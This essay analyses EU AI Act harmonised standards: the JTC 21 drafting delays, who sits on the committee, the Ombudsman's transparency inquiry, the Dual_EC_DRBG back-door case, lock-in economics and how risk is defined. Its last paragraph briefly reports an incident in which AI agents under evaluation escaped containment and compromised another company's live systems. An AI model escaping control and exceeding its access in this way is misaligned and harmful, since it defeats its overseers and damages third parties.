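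The standards bodies will get more work because the regulation requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

### Where the other standards stand

In July 2026 the Luxembourg government's quality portal listed EN 18286 among JTC 21's published standards and most of the other requested standards as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). "Under development" covers everything from an early draft to a text in its final vote. The German standards body DIN (2026) has a more recent entry for risk management.

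| Subject | Winter 2025–26 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft finished in December and sent to the Commission | Open for comments in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | Under revision, with a target of 15 June for the next step | Under development in July |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | Under revision, with the same target | Under development in July |
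| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | One draft, sent to the Commission before its enquiry | Three separate drafts under development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Draft about to go to the Commission | Not on the July list of main projects, which gives this number to transparency |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Drafters rewriting it after the Commission's review | Under development in July |
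| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | New start for the editorial team, with an enquiry planned for February | Under development in July |

The group working on risk management set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Providers using the first edition may therefore have a procedure for managing risks but less help identifying them.

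Human oversight now has its own draft. This could help the drafters, since a dispute over logging no longer has to delay a requirement that the overseer can stop a decision. But separate drafts also mean more enquiries, more votes and more chances for the documents to contradict one another.

EN 18286 was cited a little under a year after its enquiry opened. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late August 2027, about three months before the first group of duties begins. Any draft that enters its enquiry after December 2026 would probably not be cited before those duties begin. A draft that passes the first time could be quicker, especially if it uses the October shortcut.

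The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Unless several standards move much faster than EN 18286 did, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request a second time.

### Weighing the explanations

The original timetable was too short even for an ordinary standard. CEN and CENELEC's averages for 2024, without the time the Commission spends preparing a request, can be set beside the plan for the AI Act and the actual history of EN 18286:

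| Phase | Average (years) | Plan for the AI Act (years) | EN 18286 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From request to adopted standard | 3.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| From adopted standard to citation | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The plan allowed the usual time for the last phase but cut drafting time by more than a third. EN 18286 took about as long to write as the average harmonised standard. The Commission then cited it in three months, perhaps because its officials had followed the drafting closely, but the standard still missed the Act's original date by ten weeks. An average standard requested on the same day would have been cited in October 2027, 14 months after the original date but just before the new one.

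Lawmakers could have known most of this when they chose the date, because standards had taken a long time to draft before. The deadline allowed 15 months less than the average drafting time, which mostly ensured that it would have to be postponed. Still, a tight deadline can make a committee work faster, and a later one might have led to later standards.

The novelty of the task is a better explanation than the timetable for why the other standards have fallen behind EN 18286. Organisations have run quality management systems for decades, so the drafters of EN 18286 had plenty of models, but there is much less to copy for bias or human oversight. Most of the other standards were still under development in July 2026, and the risk management draft was still open for comments that autumn, more than three years after the request.

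The Commission made this harder by requesting objectively verifiable criteria and standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defines as good practice based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A committee can't consolidate findings that researchers haven't made yet. In its checklist, the Commission also expects tests to be reproducible. For human oversight, this could mean that two auditors who watch the same official at work must reach the same verdict.

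Novelty explains less of the delay to the risk management standard, which is also a familiar kind of process standard. Members asked the working group to reconsider more than 400 of its decisions on that draft. Some of these requests may reflect open technical questions, but there were so many that members probably also disagreed about what companies should have to do.

The size of the committee probably made such disagreements slower to settle. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, and the standards bodies say many of the experts are new to drafting standards. This is compatible with the Commission's complaint about a shortage of expertise, since a committee can have plenty of people to comment on a clause but very few who know how to write one that an auditor can test. The small drafting group was a sensible response to that shortage, but it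 could not reduce the number of people entitled to object at the enquiry.

Whether work on the standards started late depends on what counts as the start. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 almost two years before the Commission requested the standards, and the request came more than a year before the Act became law. If the Commission had made the request when it proposed the Act in April 2021, a standard written at the average pace would have been ready by September 2025. But the drafters would have spent three years working from a text that Parliament and the Council kept changing. In fact, they had the final text for only nine months before their first deadline. An earlier start would have helped more with subjects that were unlikely to change much, such as logging, than with those that depended on the wording of the law.

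The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duties, so JTC 21 also had to write a separate standard, EN 18286. This may not have added much delay, because European committees have recently finished their own harmonised standards more than a year faster, on average, than those that build on international work.

There is little direct evidence that companies delayed the standards on purpose. They had a motive, since a late standard made the law more likely to be postponed. However, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays 14 months before the Commission proposed to tie the law's duties to the standards, so that proposal cannot have caused those delays. Companies might still have hoped already for some kind of postponement.

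JTC 21's other work allows a rough comparison, like Simcoe's at the IETF. The committee also wrote EN 18274, a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which was not one of the ten requested subjects and gave companies less to fight over. It entered its enquiry in September 2025, passed, and was published by July 2026. EN 18286, the quality management standard, entered its enquiry about six weeks later, failed, and was adopted that July. If companies were trying to delay EN 18286 at that stage, they did not slow it much. But EN 18286 had priority, two standards are a very small sample, and the comparison leaves out the years of drafting before the enquiry, when delay would have been easier to hide.

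## Who objects to a draft standard, and what do objections change?

A company that wants to delay a standard and an engineer who has found a dangerous gap in it can both submit comments on the draft, and the working group has to deal with each one. Whether a comment changes the text depends partly on how good it is, but also on who sends it, how they word it and how many votes stand behind it.

### From comment to appeal

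Suppose a tenants' association reads the draft standard on human oversight and notices that it requires an overseer but does not let that person stop a decision. The association has no vote in JTC 21, so it sends its comment to its national standards body, where a committee of experts decides whether to include it in the country's response.

The national body enters the comment in a table, with the clause number, a label (general, technical or editorial), the reason and the proposed new wording. The wording matters because the editor can put a sentence such as "the overseer shall be able to hold any decision before it takes effect" straight into the draft, which isn't possible with a complaint such as "oversight is too weak".

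The project editor then proposes to accept the comment, accept it in part or reject it, and the working group decides. Accepting a comment in part can defeat its purpose. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so if the editor writes that the overseer "should" be able to hold a decision, a provider can ignore the sentence and still pass an audit.

A national body that dislikes the working group's answer to a comment can ask the group to reconsider, as members did with hundreds of decisions on the risk management draft. It can also vote against the whole draft. A small country can rarely change the result alone, so it needs allies. The votes against EN 18286 obliged the working group to deal with the comments before publication.

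The last step inside the standards system is an appeal. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a participating national body can appeal if it believes that a committee broke the procedures, or that a decision harms trade or a public interest such as safety or health. A tenants' association cannot appeal directly. Drafting and voting continue during an appeal, which limits its use as a way to stall.

Under European law, a member state or the European Parliament can also object formally after the Commission has cited a standard, if they think the text does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies may already be building to the standard by then.

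### Who takes part in JTC 21

Nobody outside JTC 21 can look up who the committee's experts work for. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even the European Commission officials who follow the committee can see only which national body appointed each expert.

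Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made its own count in January 2025. Of the 143 members it identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group had no official list of affiliations, so it may have missed or misclassified some members.

The committee's own survey suggests the opposite. In March 2025, its task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire, and 146 of 195 eligible experts replied. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

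This result depends on who replied. More than half of the 146 respondents means at least 74 people, but they would be only 38% of the total if all 49 experts who did not answer worked in industry. The "independents" category is also unclear, because a self-employed consultant with corporate clients might choose it, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. Both figures could therefore be roughly right. Both suggest that people with commercial work are a large part of the committee, but neither shows who attends meetings or writes the text.

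People from outside large companies lead some of the groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation has led the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

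EU law gives these four organisations a recognised role in standardisation, which the Commission helps to fund. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards, not just AI. They still told the Commission's evaluators that long projects, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills make it hard to have an effect. A consumer expert who can attend one meeting in three may count the same in a survey as a corporate expert who attends every meeting and drafts text between meetings.

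Better data would help settle the argument. Simcoe measured commercial interest at the IETF using the email addresses on its mailing lists. A researcher could not repeat his study on JTC 21 because comparable data is not available.

### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC accept that the European standards system has worked for ordinary products. Their paper *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) credits it with more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but calls it "ill-equipped" for newer problems such as the risks of AI to consumers. The groups want lawmakers to rewrite the 2012 regulation with a clearer division of roles.

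AI standards differ from other product standards partly because of what they certify. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that lets a product circulate in the EU, had never before been used to certify that a product respects fundamental rights. A committee can test how hot a kettle's handle gets without taking a view on justice, but that is harder to do when testing for bias.

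Suppose the city's fraud system stops 100 housing payments in each of two districts. In each district, 95 of those payments are fraudulent and five belong to honest tenants. If the first district has 1,000 honest tenants and the second has 100, an honest tenant in the second is ten times as likely to lose a payment. The system would pass a standard that compares how often its accusations are correct, but fail one that compares the risk to honest tenants. Engineers can calculate both rates, but their training does not prepare them to decide which one the law should require to be equal across districts.

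The objection is that a private committee should not make this choice, especially when most people affected by it have no vote and cannot see who does. Trade unions have a similar complaint about standards for systems that hire or monitor workers. A clause on acceptable error rates can affect who gets an interview, and employers and their suppliers can afford to send more people to the committee than applicants can.

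The Commission replies that the work needs people who know how AI systems are built, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It also points to several checks. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the Commission reviews the final text before it has legal effect.

These checks catch some problems better than others. An official can spot a clause that contradicts the AI Act. It is harder to object to a choice between the two fairness measures, because both could be a reasonable reading of a law that asks for suitable data and appropriate accuracy. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard as long as the text meets the legal requirements. If it regards the choice of measure as technical, no public authority decides which one is used.

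If the committee did not set a standard, each provider would choose its own measure, probably in private, and could pick one its product already passed. The Commission could write common specifications instead, which would put an accountable institution in charge but would not by itself give the tenants a vote. The stronger case is for splitting the work, with lawmakers or the Commission deciding whose risk matters and how much difference is tolerable, and the committee working out how to measure it.

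### Cost, overlap and clauses that nobody can test

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties and complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. A medical device manufacturer, for example, may already run a quality management system under ISO 13485. If EN 18286 requires similar records in a different format, the company has to pay to keep both sets for much the same protection.

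Small firms also object that much of the cost is the same however much a company sells. If preparing for an audit costs €100,000, that is 5% of sales for a company that sells €2 million a year, and 0.05% for one that sells €200 million. A large developer may welcome a demanding standard that its smaller rivals cannot afford. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for new standardisation rules is also meant to give smaller companies more representation, EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

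A complaint that two standards overlap can be a good reason to merge their paperwork, but it is a poor reason to drop a requirement that appears in only one of them. For example, ISO 13485, which covers quality management for medical devices, does not address whether an official in a benefits office can release a payment.

Engineers tend to object to clauses that sound right but give an auditor nothing to check, such as a bare demand for "meaningful" oversight. The Commission agrees in principle. In its checklist, it asks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

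Under the same checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. The tenant needs a release button, which is a property of the product, but also enough trained staff to use it before the rent is due, which depends on the company. The criterion cannot be absolute, since the Commission has cited EN 18286, which covers how providers organise themselves. But in the standards on the AI system itself, it gives drafters a reason to leave out the part of oversight that depends on people.

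Requiring clauses to be testable can also limit whose concerns get into the standard. Cybersecurity specialists can usually turn a concern into a test, while an equality body may have solid evidence that a kind of system discriminates but no agreed way to measure the discrimination. If the committee drops every clause without a test, the standard will be easy to audit but will leave out some of the harms the law was written to prevent.

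### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory objected to the process itself. In December 2024 it asked the European Commission whether secret minutes and an unpublished list of participants allowed for democratic control. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle for standards organisations and part of the code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC remind participants of at the start of each meeting. The same code also restricts what participants may reveal about each other.

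The group asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it did not hold them. By then the group had complained, on 16 July, to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for the expert groups that advise it on policy.

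The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, containing 13 questions for the Commission. She was struck by the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That statement was hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott Construction* judgment of 2016, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

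In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that duty and described its observers and reviews, but refused nearly everything the complainant had asked for. Members of an expert group must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.

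This is a good argument against copying the expert-group rules in full, but not against publishing affiliations. A committee can let an AI company's employee take part and still publish the employer's name. On that point, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards and hold the copyright in them.

In March 2024, the Court ruled on a request by two non-profit organisations for copies of harmonised standards. It found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing them, even though they were under copyright (Euronews, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same openness should apply while standards are being written. The Commission disagreed, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. Until then, it said, it had to refuse access to drafts and minutes where disclosure would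 harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Under the Commission's reading, the public gains a right to see the text only once an objection can no longer change that edition. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by opening the draft to comments, but the draft doesn't show which alternatives the committee rejected, who opposed them or why.

In April 2026 Anjinho told the Commission that its answers had clarified its monitoring role and its efforts to include more groups. Questions about transparency remained. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

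On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, in a decision announced two days later (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society.

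Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so. The announcement's title, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), overstates the outcome. An Ombudsman's decision does not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN and CENELEC, so either the Commission or the standards bodies could decline.

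The inquiry took 16 months from complaint to decision, and the Commission cited EN 18286 in the meantime, so any new openness can help only with the standards still in progress. The Commission has some leverage, because its request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they involve small firms and civil society. That request expires in February 2027, and the Commission could ask for published affiliations in the next one.

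### The warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG

Openness does little good if committees ignore what outsiders find. For six years, the US standards agency NIST ignored what outsiders had found about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

NIST published the method in June 2006 as one of four in the standard SP 800-90. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on other people's, had promoted the method. The generator uses two fixed, public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible.

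The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. In each round it calculates *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output. It also calculates *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. That person sees the output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator held back, and recovers *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives:

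*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

This is the next secret number, so the person can predict everything the generator produces from then on. Nobody else can do this or tell whether such a person exists.

The first warnings concerned a smaller fault. In March 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was not quite random, because the generator released too many bits of each point. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko confirmed the problem in May, but NIST still published the method. In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the back door at a conference, showing that about 32 bytes of output were enough to recover the secret number.

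Shumow and Ferguson suggested releasing fewer bits and generating a new random *Q*, which would have taken little effort. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. The standard already described how users could generate their own points, but products that needed US government certification had to use the published ones. NIST left the algorithm in the standard.

Even earlier, in 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer on the project, had asked where *Q* came from. A colleague answered that the NSA had ruled out generating it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. The exchange became public only after the scandal.

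In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had worked to get the weakness into the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method within days, removed it from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. By then the security company RSA had made the method the default in one of its software libraries. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point.

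NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel recommended that NIST build enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST set out a revised process, committing to openness, balance, technical merit and public review of drafts. This makes comments harder to hide, but the critics of Dual_EC_DRBG had published their findings from the start, and NIST had no duty to answer them.

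### Telling a warning from a delaying tactic

Published affiliations can help a committee decide which objections to examine more closely, but not whether an objection is true. A company that gains from delay has good reason to keep objecting, so its comments deserve some suspicion, though it can still be right. Commercial interest is also an incomplete guide to whom to suspect, since the NSA had no product to sell.

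A better sign is whether someone with no stake in the outcome can check the claim. Any competent cryptographer could check Shumow and Ferguson's algebra. A reviewer can't check a comment that a clause "needs further study" unless the objector also says what the study should measure and which result would settle the matter.

A national body that is worried about the missing stop button should drop its objection once the draft requires one. If it then finds an equally grave problem in another clause, and then another, the chair can reasonably suspect that it does not want a standard at all. The chair can see this pattern only if the committee tracks objections across meetings.

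Committees should be careful about demanding replacement wording from objectors. An objector who wants to stall can supply pages of it with the help of a good legal department, while a consumer group may have found a real failure without knowing how to fix it. It would be fairer to ask for an example of a system that satisfies the clause but still does the harm the clause should prevent, such as the benefits office with its powerless overseer.

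Examples would also help a committee use its time well. In its five days in London, the EN 18286 group could have spent half a day on each of ten objections that came with a worked example and left most editorial points to the editor.

For those few objections, a committee could also shift the burden of proof to the method's sponsor. Shumow and Ferguson showed that a back door was possible but could not show that anyone held the key, and NIST treated the lack of proof as a reason to carry on. Under the stricter rule, the sponsor would have had to show within, say, 60 days how *Q* was chosen, or accept a new one. An honest sponsor could have done either in an afternoon. A company trying to stall an AI standard could delay it by two months at most, and only after producing an example that an independent reviewer accepted.

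## What does an early standard lock in?

A committee that rejects a good objection can still fix the standard later, but the fix gets more expensive as more people rely on it. This is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge argued that while a technology is easy to change, people don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change is slow and costly. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

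*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature fields built up their safety norms over decades, often after accidents, while a new technology has little or no such experience to draw on. Collingridge advised people in that position to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct easily. An early standard can fail this test by locking in an inferior rule that persists even after people know about a better one.

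### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that lock-in can happen even if every user chooses sensibly. In his model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Say half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, because a popular technology has more trained staff and more compatible products.

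At first, all users pick their own favourite. A user who prefers B values A at 8 plus the number of A's adopters and B at 10 plus the number of B's, so they choose A once it leads by more than 2 adopters. From then on, every user chooses A and its lead keeps growing. If users arrive in random order, either A or B gains such a lead after nine users on average, and in a quarter of cases after the first three.

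Suppose A has 97 users and B has three when researchers discover a flaw in A that reduces its value to each user by 20. If they had found it at the start, everyone would have chosen B. Now everyone would gain if A's users all moved to B together, but none of them would gain by moving alone. Even a newcomer who prefers B gets 85 from A (8 + 97 − 20) and only 13 from B, though B would give them 110 if the other 100 users were all on it.

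Lock-in depends on how much users benefit from one another's choices. If an option stopped gaining value after its second adopter, no lead would be worth more than 2 and both technologies would survive. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger for a protocol, which is useless unless other people's software supports it, than for a checklist that a company can use alone.

Farrell and Saloner asked in 1985 why users in this position would not simply switch together. They found that companies with the same preferences do switch if each knows what the others want. The trouble starts when they are unsure. Imagine two developers that each get 10 from the old standard and would get 12 if both used a new one, but a developer that moves alone gets 4. If *p* is the chance that the other follows, moving first is worthwhile only if:

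12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 10, so *p* > 0.75

If two developers would both follow, but each puts the other's chance of following at 70%, they will stay where they are and lose 2 each. Talking helps if both want to move, and a standards committee gives them a place to do it. Farrell and Saloner also found, in a 1986 paper, that users can make the opposite mistake, with new users moving to a new technology too soon and stranding those who still depend on the old one.

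### What survives of the QWERTY story

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that its layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers needed to keep the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout that offices used, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. QWERTY therefore remained the standard after jamming stopped being a problem, despite competition from the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost of retraining within ten days.

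Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in 1990, arguing that the Navy study was badly designed and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was probably involved in it. In a 1956 test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak did worse than QWERTY typists given the same amount of extra practice. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, some employer would have retrained its typists and kept the profit.

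QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse products. It still shows that an accident of timing can decide which of two roughly equal options everyone uses. Drafters also shouldn't assume that an old standard is a bad one, and anyone who wants to replace it should have to show that the alternative works better.

The argument about profit applies less well to safety standards. An employer that retrains its typists pays for the training and gets the benefit. In the benefits office, a better oversight standard would cost the city and its supplier money, but most of the gain would go to tenants. A bad rule could persist for years because no one would profit from replacing it.

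### Auditors, certificates and clause numbers

Institutions can lock in a standard even if the technology it covers is easy to change. Auditors train on its text, certification bodies sell certificates of compliance with it, and companies organize their records by its clauses. A committee that spent years negotiating a compromise may also be reluctant to reopen it. Certification rules for Dual_EC_DRBG required products to use the published points, which kept those suspect points in use after outsiders had shown how to replace them.

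Barkett and colleagues give an example from aviation. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing modified its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it let Boeing certify the plane as a variant, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software that relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the nose down. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. Poor engineering and weak supervision contributed, but the approval rules had rewarded Boeing for staying close to an old design.

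The AI Act gives companies a milder incentive of the same kind. Its exemption for systems already on sale could discourage a provider from making a safety improvement that counts as a significant design change.

References between standards make each one harder to revise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes EN 18286, the quality management standard, as the structural backbone of the European set. Its October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards lists, referred readers to Annex F of the risk management draft for more on fundamental rights. By May 2026, the risk management draft had no Annex F, and the material on fundamental rights was in Annex C. The risk management draft also depended on a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee had split into three by July.

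An editor can correct such references in minutes while the documents are still drafts. Once they are published and laws and contracts cite them, even moving an annex can mean changing several documents.

### The management-system template

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, follows a template that ISO developed for other subjects. ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security have the same main headings, including leadership, planning, support, operation and improvement. A company that already holds one of those certificates can extend its existing audits and records to AI, and an auditor who knows the template has less to learn.

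Other documents now depend on ISO/IEC 42001. According to ETUC, ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001, and in late 2025 they were working on implementation guidance and a handbook for small firms. ETUC also reported that CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry until February 2026 on adopting 42001 in Europe. That standard was never meant to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so companies could face two European standards for managing AI, only one of which helps them show that they comply.

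The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act, but the draft of EN 18286 still takes many definitions, such as those of "audit", "competence" and "corrective action", from ISO's common text for management systems. Two annexes match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

Even so, the law led the drafters to depart from the template in important ways. In Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" means complying with the Act's obligations for providers. Smith also notes that the standard may not let providers make arbitrary choices, such as picking from the lists of controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001. This suggests that drafters can depart from a template if a law gives them a definite reason to.

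The main idea they kept is that an auditor examines an organisation. In the benefits office, that auditor would ask whether the supplier has a process for designing human oversight and would find a signed procedure. Only an auditor who also looked at the screen would notice that it has no release button. Whether or not management-system certificates change how companies behave, the template makes it easy to overlook the product.

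*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for anyone who writes AI rules. Copying existing rules keeps things simpler but entrenches those rules further, while writing different ones allows improvements but adds to the confusion. Copying makes sense for record-keeping and internal audits, because AI doesn't change them much. It is riskier for human oversight, where the older standards offer little to copy.

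### Risk as probability combined with severity

Definitions can be even harder to change than templates, because every later requirement builds on them. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The wording follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for drafters of product safety standards. According to ETUC, the Commission included the definition in its amended request to CEN and CENELEC to settle drafting difficulties.

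The Act does not specify how to combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The obvious method is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. A system certain to make 1,000 errors costing €1 each then has an expected loss of €1,000, as does a system with a 0.001 chance of causing a €1 million loss. An insurer with thousands of similar policies could reasonably treat the two alike, but a regulator might not, especially if the €1 million loss is a person's life or home.

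Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write that expected risk has a blind spot, because an extreme but unlikely harm can end up in the lowest category. They argue that the Act does not classify practices this way. It bans some regardless of how likely harm is, and it allows exceptions for certain purposes. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, even though the expected harm to the workers could be the same in both cases.

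They recommend combining two other approaches. Under a severity-first approach, the assessor sorts harms by severity, then estimates probabilities for those above a threshold. A balancing analysis weighs the harm against the system's purpose, and the reduction in risk against the cost of regulation.

Assessors who look only for severe harms will miss small ones that add up. A social media post may affect a user's mood only slightly, but as Gasiola and colleagues note, such effects can accumulate over many posts. Assessors should therefore check the total effect as well as applying a severity threshold to each post.

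Even the probability depends on whether the assessor measures it per stopped payment or over the system's lifetime, and a supplier could truthfully report either figure. Suppose each payment that the city's system stops has a one in 10,000 chance of making an honest tenant lose their home. If the system stops 20,000 payments over its lifetime, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one honest tenant loses their home is about 86%.

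A supplier could also benefit from testing too little. If 300 tests produce no serious failure, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, so the expected loss is also zero, however severe a failure would be. A cautious assessor would use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1% after 300 clean tests and about 10% after 30. If a failure would cost €1 million, the expected cost of each use could then be as high as €10,000 after 300 tests or €100,000 after 30. The simple method gives zero in both cases, so the supplier has no reason to run the extra 270 tests.

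Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". It matters because the Act relies on providers to assess their own systems and, in some cases, to decide whether the high-risk duties apply at all. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it easier to spot when a provider has picked a convenient one.

The definitions in the risk management draft, prEN 18228, do not require providers to multiply probability by severity. The enquiry version of May 2026, in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, again defines risk as a "combination" of the two, with a note that severity need not be a number. A provider that rates harms as "minor" or "severe" therefore has no severity figure to multiply. But the definitions do not rule out multiplication for providers that use numbers, and the method of estimating risk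 is in a separate clause, 6.3.

The draft also defines some fundamental rights as absolute, meaning that they can't be limited under any circumstances. This gives providers a basis for rejecting a risk to such a right even when harm is unlikely. Another note counts the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm as part of the probability of harm, so giving the official in the benefits office a release button would lower the assessed risk.

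Providers have to set objective criteria for the risks they will accept, but the standard does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could reach different verdicts on the same chance of a tenant losing their home, each in line with its own criteria.

Many engineers already use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes grids that typically have three to eight bands on each side. The designer of a matrix can mark as unacceptable almost every combination that involves a catastrophe, which avoids the blind spot. But wide bands hide large differences. If "remote" covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, two systems can share a cell even though one is 100 times as likely to cause the harm.

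Severity also increases with the vulnerability of the people affected, according to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025). A ten-day delay in a housing payment might be minor for a tenant with savings and severe for one without.

The word "combination" is now in the Act, the Commission's request and the draft standard, so replacing it would take years. The method is still easier to change, because the standard isn't due to be published until 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards. But if the draft passes its enquiry and the committee uses the October 2025 shortcut, companies may build their first scoring systems around the current wording of clause 6.3.

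### The pause on new European projects

A standards body can also lock in its choice of subjects. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC did this on 30 September 2025, when they paused new AI projects outside the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the boards acknowledged that some of the proposed projects responded to market needs. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. In practice, a working group also had to finish dealing with the comments before starting anything new.

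JTC 21 had already moved in this direction at its November 2024 meeting, where its strategic advisory group said the work programme should focus on the requested standards and give other projects less priority. The preliminary projects at the time included guidance on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights and on tools for handling ethical issues.

The pause made sense because every extra project would have taken time that the committee's few experienced drafters needed for the late standards. It is also easier to reverse than a published definition, since the boards can end it with another decision.

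The drawback is that the committee's agenda stays close to the one the Commission drew up in December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people were then planning for AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Barkett and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another company's live systems. Under the pause, a European project on containing agents during testing would have to wait unless the boards accepted that it was linked to the request.

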